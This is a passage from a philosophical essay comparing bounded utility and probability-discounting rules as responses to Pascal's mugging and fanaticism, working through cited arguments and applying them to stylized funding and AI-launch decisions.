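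Suppose B is 10^12 and a life of suffering is as bad as a saved life is good. An AI company must choose between two policies. The first will certainly cause two trillion digital minds to suffer. The second has a 95% chance of causing 10^20 to suffer and a 5% chance of causing none to suffer. The first policy has an expected utility of about −0.96 × 10^12 and the second −0.95 × 10^12. The company should therefore choose the second, even though its expected number of suffering minds is nearly 50 million times higher.

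Large reductions in suffering can also count for very little. If the limit applies to total suffering in the world, and 10^14 digital minds would otherwise suffer, sparing nine tenths of them adds only about as much utility as saving 4,100 people would if nobody were suffering. If people mistreat digital minds, as some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected, a lower limit on utility would make the difference between a bad outcome and a vastly worse one seem trivial. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory must accept extreme long shots, refuse some excellent trades or give up transitivity. They think the case against limits is especially strong for bad outcomes.

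An agent could keep the upper limit and drop the lower one. The mugger could then no longer tempt her with happy days, but he could threaten to create suffering instead. She would also go back to counting the prohibition as 10^50 deaths.

### How much value already exists

If the limit applies to all the value in the world, the importance of an action depends on how much value already exists. Barrett imagines someone who is almost certain that the world contains 10^10 happy lives, but assigns a probability of 10^-18 to the possibility that it contains only her. She can choose "Big if Big", which adds 10^60 lives if the world is big, or "Small if Small", which adds one life if the world is small.

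If 10^10 lives are close enough to the limit, Small if Small is better. With Baker's function and B = 10^8, for example, Big if Big adds about 3 × 10^-79 units of utility and Small if Small adds about 10^-18. Barrett considers this worse than fanaticism because the agent gives up a near certainty of an enormous gain for a tiny chance of a tiny gain.

The problem is most serious in a very large universe. Suppose B is 10^12 and distant galaxies contain 10^14 happy lives. Saving a person on Earth then adds less than 10^-86 units of utility. Now suppose an agent thinks there is a one in a million chance that these galaxies are empty and humans are alone. She should prefer an action that saves one person if humans are alone to an action that saves all 8 billion if the galaxies are inhabited. Almost everything she does would depend on a hypothesis about distant galaxies that she thinks is almost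 certainly false.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case. The historians of a Utopia record a long and happy past, but they can't quite rule out that earlier generations falsified the records to hide a terrible one. If utility is bounded, a policy that helps a few people only if the records are false may be better than one that helps everyone alive if they are accurate. Bounded utility can therefore even favor policies that are unlikely to help anyone.

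The agent could avoid this by applying the limit only to the difference she makes, so that distant lives she can't affect don't count. Beckstead and Thomas mention this idea but note objections. One difficulty is that she might choose an option with worse overall prospects. Suppose 10^14 people will live if a coin lands heads and die if it lands tails. She might choose to save one further person however the coin lands, rather than save two further people and reverse the bet so that the 10^14 live if it lands tails.

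The second option is better, because the 10^14 people still have an even chance of living and one more person survives either way. But if B is 10^12, reversing the bet counts as a loss of almost 10^12 on heads and a gain of almost 10^12 on tails. These cancel, so the second option has a utility of almost zero, while the first has a utility of 1. By this measure, the agent should choose the first.

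### The five decisions with a limit of 10^12 lives

For the five decisions, we set B at 10^12 lives. We apply it to the difference an option makes compared with doing nothing or, for the rushed launch, with waiting.

The agent must apply the limit before multiplying by any probabilities. On the view that digital lives count, the digital-population grant has an expected value of 10^25 lives. If the funder applied the limit to that figure, the grant would count as 10^12 lives. Multiplying by her 10% credence in the view would leave 10^11, and she would still make the grant. To reject it, she has to apply the limit to the 10^40 lives at stake. But the view may also require her to maximize expected value. In that case, she is rejecting its approach to factual risks as well as being cautious about whether it is true.

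| Decision | Expected utility | Choice | Limits that give the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | Grant about 80, alternative 20 | Make the grant | Above about 2 × 10^9 |
| Digital-population grant | Grant 0.0001, alternative 20 | Save 20 lives | Below 2 × 10^17 |
| Acausal policy | First policy about 10^9, second policy 20 | Save 19 lives | Above about 1,000 |
| Prohibition | Grant about −10^6, nothing 0 | Do nothing | All |
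| Rushed launch | Launch about 5 × 10^10, wait 0 | Launch early | Above about 1,900 |

The limit hardly affects the ordinary grant, because 8 billion lives are less than 1% of 10^12. It leaves the digital-population grant with almost no expected value, because the combined probability is so small that even 10^12 lives contribute only 0.1 × 10^-15 × 10^12 = 0.0001.

With bounded utility, the directors would still adopt the acausal policy and rush the launch. Their credences of 0.1% and 5% are not very small, and 10^12 lives is an enormous gain compared with a loss of 1 life or 100. Bounding does make their credence matter more, but few people would find the difference reassuring. The directors would wait if their credence in the view that favours launching fell below about 10^-10, rather than 10^-28 without a limit.

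Any limit low enough to stop the rushed launch would also wrongly stop the ordinary grant. The directors wait only if B is below about 1,900 lives. But the grant has a 10^-8 chance of making a difference, so it is worth more than 20 lives only if B is above 2 billion.

The prohibition is a worse problem, because no value of B lets the funder make the grant. Her grant has a 10^-8 chance of making a difference, so it adds at most 10^-8 × B. Her credence in the prohibition is 10^-6, so the prohibition subtracts 10^-6 × B. The loss is at least 100 times the gain whatever B is, because lowering the limit reduces the badness of violating the prohibition and the most the grant could achieve by the same factor.

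The funder could make the grant if she used different limits for gains and losses, keeping the limit on gains at 10^12 and setting the limit on losses below 80 million lives. But then she would have to regard a policy that killed all 8 billion people as hardly worse than one that killed 300 million.

Bounded utility and a robustness screen with a 1% threshold fail in different cases. The screen gives no weight to the prohibition, but it rules out the rushed launch however large the possible gain. A utility limit of 10^12 doesn't affect ordinary trade-offs, so the directors wait if the gain is 1,000 lives under the view with 5% credence and launch if it is 10,000.

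### Replies in defence of bounded utility

Defenders of bounded utility can reply that unbounded utility has worse problems. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game saves 2 lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8), so the total is infinite, even though every possible result saves a finite number of lives. An agent who maximizes expected value without a bound should therefore prefer playing the game to any result the game could produce. If the bound B is 10^12, the game is worth only about 40 lives.

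Tarsney uses this to argue that unbounded preferences are irrational. Suppose an agent can take a ticket for such a game and, after learning her prize, exchange the prize for a second ticket, to a less generous version. Whatever she wins, she will prefer the second ticket because its expected value is infinite. Since she can foresee this, she does better to choose a third ticket, which allows no exchange and has prizes between those of the other two. But taking the first ticket and keeping her prize would certainly have given her a better result.

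An agent with bounded utility avoids this trap, because she never values a game more than every prize it offers. Tarsney also thinks that rational people must prefer an option that is at least as likely as another to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. An agent with bounded utility meets this requirement as long as more value always means more utility. He concludes that she is rational, though he also allows other attitudes to risk.

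This defence applies only to a limit on total value. A limit on the difference an agent makes can violate Tarsney's requirement, as it did when reversing the coin toss would have saved one more person. Anyone who relies on Tarsney's support for bounded utility therefore has to accept that their choices may depend on how many people live in distant galaxies.

Tarsney gives an example in which that dependence looks reasonable. A black hole will destroy life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft to let a few people escape. Each design works if a different one of two rival, equally likely theories of physics is true. The universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations if the first theory is true, and probably contains none if the second is. Everyone's chances are the same with either design, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the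 second, because intelligent life will then probably survive somewhere whichever theory is true. A limit on total value supports this preference, since one more civilization adds more utility to an otherwise empty universe than to one with millions of others.

The same attitude may help with an objection from Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), which shows that, if value adds up across people, bounded theories sometimes recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose 10^14 people are in danger and B is 10^12. One option has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Another is certain to save 49% of them, chosen by lottery. Each person has a better chance of surviving with the first option, but the second has about twice the expected utility. Tarsney denies that we must compare options from each person's point of view. On his approach,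 it can be rational to accept a slightly lower chance of survival for everyone to make sure that many people survive.

But he concedes that bounded utility doesn't satisfy all our intuitions against fanaticism. If humanity will probably survive and have a very good future, saving a life today will most likely add little utility, because the total will already be close to the limit. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5%, survival would lead to 10^14 happy lives, and B is again 10^12. Counting only future value, saving 20 lives for certain adds about 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit of utility, because the 20 lives matter only if humanity dies out. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 billion adds 10^-11 × 10^12 = 10 units, so the agent should lower the risk and let the 20 people die.

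## Discounting small probabilities as an alternative

Whereas bounded utility limits how much an outcome can count, discounting treats very small probabilities as zero. This fits the usual complaint that the mugger's promise is too unlikely to take seriously. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. It is hard to say what the ignored probability should be a probability of. Philosophers have considered at least four answers, and each of the later ones avoids a fault in the one before.

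### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

The simplest rule sets a threshold ε and drops every outcome less probable than that. If an option's outcomes have values v and probabilities p, its discounted value is

V = (sum of p × v) / (sum of p),

where both sums include only outcomes with p of at least ε. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith (2014) have defended rules of this kind. As Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, points out, Smith holds only that rational people may ignore tiny probabilities, not that they must.

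Barrett tests such rules on Long-Shot Utopia, a version of his Likely Utopia in which the research has only a 10^-18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The donor can still save 1,000 lives for certain by giving to a malaria charity instead. The research has an expected value of 10^-18 × 10^27 = 10^9 lives, so a donor who maximizes expected value funds it. If she instead ignores probabilities below 10^-5, she counts the research as worth nothing and gives to the charity.

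When someone ignores small probabilities, her choices can depend on how finely she divides the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an offer of ten years of happy life with a probability of one half. If she treats this as a single outcome, its probability is far above the threshold for being ignored. But the ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. If she lists them separately, she will ignore them all and see no reason to accept the offer.

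Forecasts about AI are easy to divide like this. An analyst could split a 5% risk of human extinction into 10,000 scenarios that differ in date, place and technical cause. If the scenarios were equally likely, each would have a probability of 5 × 10^-6, and a funder who ignores probabilities below 10^-5 would ignore the whole risk. The funder could instead drop the least likely outcomes only until their total probability reaches ε, so that she never drops everything. But which outcomes are the least likely would still depend on how the analyst divided them.

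### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, which drops outcomes for being unusually good or bad as well as unlikely. An agent applies it in four steps:

1. Put an outcome in the upper tail if the probability of doing at least that well is below ε.
2. Put an outcome in the lower tail if the probability of doing at least that badly is below ε.
3. Calculate the option's expected value on the assumption that its outcome is in neither tail.
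4. If two options tie, choose the one with the higher ordinary expected value.

Splitting extinction into 10,000 scenarios now makes no difference. The scenarios are all about equally bad, and the probability of an outcome at least that bad is 5%, so none of them is in the lower tail.

In Long-Shot Utopia, the donor still chooses the charity. Barrett then adds a 1% chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever she does.

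| Option | Lives with probability 0.99 − 10^-18 | Lives with probability 10^-18 | Lives with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10^27 + 1,000 |
| Research | 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |

Both options now carry at least a 1% chance of 10^27 lives, so this outcome is no longer in the upper tail, even though the research is no more likely to succeed than before. Funding the research raises the probability of this outcome by 10^-18, which is worth 10^9 lives in expectation, so the donor should fund it.

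With disasters, too, tail discounting makes the case for asteroid defence depend on how dangerous AI is, and it is hard to see why it should. The chance that a large asteroid hits Earth this century is below one in a million. If nothing else threatened humanity, a tail discounter with a threshold of 10^-5 would give asteroid defence no weight except to break ties. If AI created a 5% risk of extinction, she would count the asteroid risk in full, because extinction would no longer be in the lower tail.

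### Difference-making discounting

Barrett is most attracted to a rule based only on what the agent changes. The agent starts with a baseline, which is what would happen regardless of her choice. For each possible state of the world, she subtracts the baseline's value from the option's value, then applies tail discounting to these differences.

In the table, the baseline is 0 lives in the first two columns and 10^27 in the last. The charity adds 1,000 lives in every column. The research adds 10^27 lives in the middle column and none in the others. Since the middle column has a probability of only 10^-18, the donor ignores it and chooses the charity, however likely the vast future is without the research.

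Like a utility limit on the difference an agent makes, this rule can favour a stochastically dominated option. An option is stochastically dominated if another option is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Barrett gives an example with five equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
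| Long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe bet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The long shot adds 1,000 lives in one of five equally likely states, and the safe bet adds one life in each. An agent who ignores probabilities below 25% will ignore the 20% chance of adding 1,000 lives and take the safe bet. But the total number of lives is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000 with the long shot, and 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with the safe bet, so the long shot dominates. Barrett would give up dominance between whole outcomes and keep it only for the differences an agent makes, but he accepts that some people will find this too much to give up.

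Barrett also draws on the philosopher Pietro Cibinel, who argues that discounting small probabilities leads to a dilemma. Discounters who consider whole outcomes remain fanatical whenever a vast outcome is fairly likely whatever they choose. If they instead consider the differences between the options' outcomes, their preferences can be cyclic, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Barrett illustrates the circle with three prizes. Cold is $1 million for certain. Medium is $50 for certain and a 95% chance of $1 million. Hot is $100 for certain and a 90% chance of $1 million. Suppose an agent ignores any chance of 5% or less and starts with Cold. If she switches to Medium, she gains $50 and loses a 5% chance of the million, which she ignores, so she will pay a small fee to switch. Medium is now her baseline, and she pays to switch to Hot for the same reason. Switching back to Cold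 would then give her an extra 10% chance of $1 million in return for $100. She doesn't ignore a 10% chance, so she pays a third fee and ends up with the prize she started with.

### Quantile discounting

Tarsney describes a rule that neither depends on a likely vast outcome nor requires matching outcomes state by state. It compares options at each quantile. An option's 50% quantile is its median outcome, and its 75% quantile is the outcome three quarters of the way up from the worst. To compare options A and B, an agent measures the range of quantiles over which each is better. If A is better over a range smaller than ε, and B is better over a range larger than a second threshold, she prefers B. If neither option meets these conditions, she needs another rule.

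In Barrett's case with the 1% baseline, the charity is better at almost every quantile and the research is better only over a range of 10^-18, so the donor chooses the charity. Quantile discounting also never favours a dominated option, because such an option isn't better at any quantile. In the five-state example, the agent has no reason to prefer the safe bet.

But the rule leads to cycles. Suppose four states are equally likely and an agent ignores any range with a probability below 30%. The table gives the number of lives saved in each state.

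| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

B is better than A by one life over 75% of the range and worse by three lives over the other 25%, so she prefers B. For the same reason, she prefers C to B, D to C, and A to D.

Tarsney proves that this problem extends beyond quantiles. Suppose an agent always prefers some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, however large the stakes of that shift. If outcomes can always get better, and she always prefers the certainty of a better outcome to the certainty of a worse one, her preferences must contain a cycle. An agent who ignores only differences below 10^-5 may have no cycle shorter than 100,000 steps, which makes her difficult to exploit. But she still has no stable ranking of the options in the cycle, and Tarsney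 considers this too serious a flaw to accept for the sake of the intuition against fanaticism.

### Long shots worth taking

Kaczmarek relays the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's objection that people who ignore small probabilities will pass up long shots worth taking and accept enormous risks for trivial rewards. For example, someone who ignores any chance of making a difference below 1 in 100,000 would take a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people in exchange for a dollar, even though the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

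In a case Kaczmarek calls Moonshot, a warlord withholds medicine that would save millions of children. In return for someone's pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would pay, but he would refuse a mugger who offered to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. If both chances are below the threshold, a rule based only on probability has to dismiss both offers.

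Kaczmarek proposes letting people ignore outlandish possibilities instead of merely improbable ones. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our best understanding of how the world works, whereas magic that crosses dimensions would force us to abandon that understanding. Kaczmarek first considers measuring only how much of our understanding a possibility would overturn, but finds that this could permit ignoring serious risks. Suppose someone who thinks string theory and a rival theory are equally likely has built a device that will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if the rival is true. The disaster would be outlandish according to the rival theory, but she obviously shouldn't switch the device on.

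He therefore counts an event as outlandish only if the models of the world that allow it together receive very little of the agent's credence. This handles Isaacs's objection better than a threshold on outcomes, because an agent can take a remote risk seriously if it fits a model she believes. But she still has to decide how low that credence must be.

### Where to put the threshold

Proposed thresholds differ enormously. Barrett reports that the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 in 1777 and the mathematician Condorcet 1 in 144,768 in 1785. Both started from everyday risks that people routinely neglect. Monton's threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion. With that threshold, the St Petersburg game is worth about 50 lives, one for each result that the agent doesn't ignore. (Barrett gives 46.)

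Wherever the threshold is set, discounting small probabilities doesn't prevent fanaticism about probabilities just above it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a tail discounter with a threshold of 0.00001 will still give up any guaranteed good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough reward. Pascal's mugger could therefore still succeed if his promise were slightly more believable.

Close to the threshold, the smallest difference in probability can also matter more than any difference in stakes. Suppose one action might create 10^80 lives, with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold, and another might create a single life, with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher. According to tail discounting, the first action is no better than the second. The same reasoning favours making a disaster arbitrarily larger to push its probability just below the threshold,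 which Beckstead and Thomas find untenable.

Barrett replies that the threshold is vague. No particular grain of sand turns a collection into a heap, yet some collections are clearly heaps and others clearly aren't. Similarly, there may be no exact number of seconds a parent can look away from a child before it counts as negligence. A vague threshold would explain why Condorcet's figure looks absurdly precise, and why no tiny reduction in probability ever seems to turn a chance that counts into one that doesn't.

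This is a reasonable answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it does little to help a funder whose case falls in the vague region. If all the plausible thresholds lie between Buffon's and Monton's, an action with a 10^-8 chance of preventing extinction is well inside that region.

### Money pumps

Even with an exact threshold, a discounter can make a series of choices, called a money pump, that is certain to leave her worse off. Kosonen developed this objection to discounting, and Barrett explains it with two boxes, Risky and Safe. There is a 10% chance that both boxes are winners. If so, Risky has an even chance of containing $1 million or nothing, and Safe contains $1,000. Otherwise, Risky contains $20 and Safe contains $10.

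Suppose an agent ignores any chance of 5% or less. She ignores Risky's 5% chance of $1 million, so she values Risky at $20. She values Safe at (0.1 × $1,000) + (0.9 × $10) = $109. She therefore pays a fee for Safe even though she could have Risky for free.

She then learns whether the boxes are winners. If they are, the chance of $1 million rises to 50%, and she values Risky at $500,000 and Safe at $1,000. If they aren't, Risky is worth $20 and Safe $10. Either way, she pays another fee to swap Safe for Risky, which she could have had for nothing.

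An agent who plans ahead would foresee the swap and take Risky at the start. But Barrett describes a variant in which planning ahead does not protect her. She can pay for Safe now, or wait until she knows whether the boxes are winners and then take either one free. She knows that if she waits she will choose Risky, which she currently values less than Safe. So she pays for Safe now, though she could have had it free by waiting.

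A discounter could avoid both traps by choosing a plan at the outset and sticking to it even if she later prefers something else, though it is controversial whether that is rational. Barrett also replies that fanatics face money pumps too, with larger losses, so the objection doesn't favour fanaticism. That reply doesn't defend discounting against bounded utility, which can avoid these traps altogether.

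### The five decisions with a threshold of 10^-5

To apply discounting to the five decisions, we treat credence in a moral view as a probability and multiply it by the probability of the outcome on that view.

| Decision | High-stakes possibility | Tail discounting | Difference-making discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | 5% risk, which the grant lowers by 10^-8 | Make the grant | Save 20 lives |
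| Digital-population grant | 0.1% chance, which the grant raises by 10^-16 | Make the grant | Save 20 lives |
| Acausal policy | 0.1% credence | Save 19 lives | Save 19 lives |
| Prohibition | 10^-6 credence | Make the grant | Do nothing |
| Rushed launch | 5% credence | Launch early | Launch early |

With tail discounting, the funder makes the ordinary grant because extinction is already 5% likely, and the grant is still worth 80 lives against 20. But she also makes the digital-population grant, for a similar reason. The digital lives have a 1% chance of existing anyway and a 10% chance of mattering, so the chance of a vast good is 0.1%, which is 100 times the threshold.

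Difference-making discounting gives the opposite result in both cases. It stops the digital-population grant, but it also gives the ordinary grant a value of zero, because that grant has only a 10^-8 chance of preventing extinction.

In the prohibition case, a difference-making discounter ignores both the terrible wrong and the benefit of the grant, so making the grant ties with doing nothing. If she breaks the tie by ordinary expected value, the 10^50 deaths still determine her choice.

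No other threshold would help her, because she needs one no higher than 10^-8 to count the benefit of the ordinary grant and one higher than 10^-6 to ignore the prohibition. The same conflict arises whenever her credence in an unwelcome view is greater than the chance that a worthwhile action makes a difference.

Whether tail discounting deals with the prohibition depends on how it treats an outcome that straddles the edge of a tail. Beckstead and Thomas note that only part of such an outcome should go into the tail, so the funder removes exactly 10^-5 of probability from each end. If she does nothing, everything she removes from the lower end is extinction risk. If she makes the grant, the prohibition makes up a tenth of what she removes there, so about 10^-6 more probability of extinction stays in the calculation. This counts against the grant as a loss of about 7,600 expected lives, far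 more than the 80 it saves, so she should do nothing.

The more careful version is also the one that satisfies stochastic dominance. If the funder does nothing, the chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction is 5%. If she makes the grant, the chance is about 5.0001%, because the prohibition adds more to it than the grant removes. Doing nothing therefore dominates making the grant. She can justify making the grant only if she treats doubts about morality differently from doubts about facts, or gives up dominance.

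Neither rule affects the acausal policy or the rushed launch, because credences of 0.1% and 5% are well above the threshold. If a tail discounter raised her threshold to 1%, she would ignore the acausal benefits and the digital population and still make the ordinary grant, but she would also ignore a 0.9% risk of human extinction. To stop the rushed launch as well, she would need a threshold above 5%, and she would then ignore the risk that the ordinary grant reduces.

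With difference-making discounting, a lower threshold works better. At Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the funder makes the ordinary grant and rejects the digital-population grant, because its chance of doing any good is 10^-16. The other three verdicts stay the same. Bounded utility with a limit of 10^12 lives recommends the same choices.

Kaczmarek's distinction applies to models of the world, but extending it to moral views could separate the ordinary grant from the prohibition. The case for the grant depends on a rare event that fits what the funder already believes, while the case for the prohibition depends on a moral view she hardly believes. She could therefore count a 10^-8 chance of preventing extinction and ignore a 10^-6 credence in the prohibition. This rule would resemble the screen's admission threshold, and it would also require her to tell moral doubts from factual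 ones. It wouldn't stop the digital-population grant, because neither the digital future nor the view that digital lives count is outlandish.

### Small contributions that add up

Difference-making discounting has a further problem when many people work towards the same goal. Suppose a million funders can each make the ordinary grant and the effects add up. Together they would lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%, which saves an expected 80 million lives. If each saves 20 lives instead, they save 20 million in total.

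With a threshold of 10^-5, each funder ignores her own reduction of 10^-8 and saves the 20 lives. If the same people decided as a group, they would consider a reduction of one percentage point, which is far above the threshold, so the same rule would lead them to make the grants instead.

A single organization can run into the same difficulty. A foundation that approves 2,000 grants as one programme reduces the risk by 2 × 10^-5, which is large enough to count. If its staff approve the same grants one at a time, each reduction is too small to count. The agent therefore has to worry about dividing her actions too finely, as well as outcomes.

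Small risks also accumulate. If a company deploys an AI system that has a one in a million chance of causing a global catastrophe, its directors could ignore the danger. But across a million such deployments with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

A discounter could reply that she should assess a whole policy, such as everything she will do in her career or everything that people in her position do. This would help with the ordinary grant, since 1,000 similar grants would reach the threshold, but the digital-population grant would need 10^11, more than one for every person alive. The reply also requires a principled way to decide whose actions to group together. The other funders will make their own decisions, so on causal decision theory one funder's choice still changes the risk by only 10^-8. On evidential decision theory, her choice might be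 evidence that many others will choose the same way, and she could count the combined effect, but the acausal policy relies on the same reasoning.

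## Arguments for accepting long shots, and uncertainty about which rule is right

Bounded utility and discounting small probabilities can both justify refusing Pascal's mugger, but each also leads to some choices that look worse than handing over the wallet. So perhaps long shots with large enough prizes are worth taking. Several arguments for this conclusion don't rely on the premise that people should maximize expected value.

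Most people's first response to fanaticism is that it is absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. In other studies, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one, or would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings are good reasons to distrust the feeling that a chance is too small to matter. But the mistakes involve probabilities of around 1%, so they don't show that a careful person would be wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10^100.

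### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each time she accepts, he offers another swap that multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
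| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | About 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | About 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | About 2 in 10^22 |

Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she has exchanged a guaranteed year for a ticket that will almost certainly give her nothing.

If each ticket is better than the one before, and betterness is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting this conclusion recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. One alternative, which they call timidity, is to say that at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. The only other option is to deny that betterness is transitive.

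An agent with bounded utility is timid. With Baker's function and a limit of 10^12 years, she makes 13 trades and stops with a 98.7% chance of ten trillion years. Tail discounting is timid too, but it protects her much less. With a threshold of 10^-5, she makes about 11,500 trades and stops with just over a 1 in 100,000 chance of the payoff. Quantile discounting avoids both recklessness and timidity only by giving up transitivity.

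Stopping after 13 trades may seem reasonable, since even a 0.1% cut in the chance of ten trillion years is a lot to lose. Beckstead and Thomas reply with an example about a raffle. There is a 10% chance that someone draws the golden ticket, which starts a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer could modify the machine to save 10,000, but it would then have a 1% chance of failing, in which case it would save 999. With a second modification, it would save 100,000 if it works and 998 if it fails.

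Each modification seems clearly worthwhile. After 1,000 of them, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and a 0.1% chance of starting a machine that saves nobody. Someone who prefers the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 must reject at least one modification, even though each loses at most one life, and only in an outcome with a 0.1% probability. A timid person doesn't have to object to this particular machine, but she must object to a version with some other numbers.

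### What happened in ancient Egypt

Wilkinson's main argument is based on an old objection to average utilitarianism. On that view, whether it is good to create a person today can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their welfare affects the average. It seems absurd that anyone should have to study Egyptology to make such a decision.

Bounded utility faces a similar objection if the limit applies to all the value in the world. To avoid it, a rule has to satisfy what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, which says that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome never changes which option is better. But Wilkinson argues that even if the rule satisfies this principle, the choices of anyone who rejects fanaticism will depend on how unsure she is about what happened in ancient Egypt.

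Suppose someone can either save 20 lives for certain or take a one in a million chance of saving a vast number. She prefers to save the 20, however vast the other number is. She is also unsure how much value ancient Egypt added to the world's total.

Saving 20 lives brings this total up to a given level only if the total would otherwise fall short by 20 or less. The long shot can do so even if the total would fall short by much more, but it succeeds only one time in a million. If her uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough, the total is so unlikely to fall short by 20 or less that the long shot gives a better chance of reaching the level.

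Wilkinson shows that this can be true for every level at once if the prize is large enough. This happens, for example, if her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, and half of the probability lies within 20 million lives of the middle. For a level at the middle of that curve, the total has about a 3 in 10 million chance of falling short by 20 lives or fewer. It falls short by some amount half the time, so the long shot makes the difference with a probability of about 5 in 10 million.

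The long shot therefore stochastically dominates saving the 20 lives, so she should take it. If she had known exactly how much value there was in ancient Egypt, she would have saved the 20.

Wilkinson adds a second case about the Indus Valley Civilisation, a Bronze Age society that scholars know less about. Suppose the person choosing could spend years on research and find out exactly how much value it contained. Whatever she learned, Background Independence would lead her to prefer saving the 20 lives. Yet until she does the research she must take the long shot, even though she already knows which option she would prefer afterwards. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

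A critic could agree with Barrett, who defends moderation by giving up stochastic dominance between whole outcomes. If only the difference an agent makes matters, uncertainty about ancient Egypt can't affect her choice.

### Each person's prospects

Another argument for fanaticism starts from the interests of individuals. Tarsney gives a general version but isn't persuaded by it. Suppose there are 100 equally likely states of the world and 100 groups of 30 possible people, all of whom would have equally good lives.

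| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | States 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Group 1 exists | Group 2 exists | One different group exists in each |
| Concentrated | All 100 groups exist | No group exists | No group exists |

The scattered prospect guarantees 30 good lives, so it is better than a prospect that guarantees 20. Every possible person has the same 1% chance of existing under the scattered prospect as under the concentrated one. According to a principle called Anteriority, two prospects are equally good if each individual has the same chance of each level of welfare under both. The concentrated prospect, a 1% chance of 3,000 good lives, is therefore as good as the scattered one and better than a guarantee of 20 good lives.

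The argument does not depend on there being 100 groups. With ten billion groups, the same reasoning implies that a one in ten billion chance of 300 billion lives is better than a guarantee of 20.

Anteriority is the premise to deny. Someone who cares about how the world turns out as a whole can prefer the scattered prospect because it guarantees 30 good lives, while the concentrated prospect will probably produce none. Tarsney's defence of bounded utility relied on the same point.

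Tarsney also shows that the argument's premises can conflict. Besides Anteriority, they include the claim that one prospect is better than another if every possible outcome of the first is better than every possible outcome of the second, and the claim that adding enough people can make any outcome better. These claims are inconsistent if prospects can have infinitely many possible outcomes and the right additions can also make any outcome worse.

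### St Petersburg games and infinite value

Gambles with infinitely many outcomes also cause problems for fanaticism. An agent who maximizes expected value, with no upper limit on value, prefers playing the St Petersburg game to any prize she could win in it. Beckstead and Thomas show that other fanatics face the same problem. Fanaticism implies that there is a prize so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than saving one life for certain. There is a second prize so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, a third so good that a 1/8 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers all these chances is at least as good as one that offers only one of them, so it must be better than every prize it could give. A fanatic who accepts this can be exploited by Tarsney's money pump with exchangeable tickets, in which she gives up whatever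 she has won for another game.

A fanatic also has to consider the possibility of infinite value. She could dismiss a game with unlimited prizes by replying that nobody will ever offer her one, but infinite value is harder to dismiss because some theories in cosmology seem to allow it. Whatever finite good is guaranteed, a fanatic prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite good. An infinite good is better than any finite one, so she should prefer any chance of infinite value, however small, to any guaranteed finite good.

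With a slightly stronger assumption, she should always choose the option with the greatest chance of infinite value, however much finite value she gives up. In the ordinary grant, for example, it would no longer matter that the grant saves an expected 80 lives and the alternative saves 20. Even the smallest difference in the chance of infinite value would determine her choice, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate it.

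Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this might change fewer decisions than one would expect, because helping humanity survive and flourish may be the best way to promote both finite and infinite value. But the reasons for those decisions would be strange. For instance, the main reason not to smoke might be to live long enough for someone to discover a way to give people infinite value, and the suffering from lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

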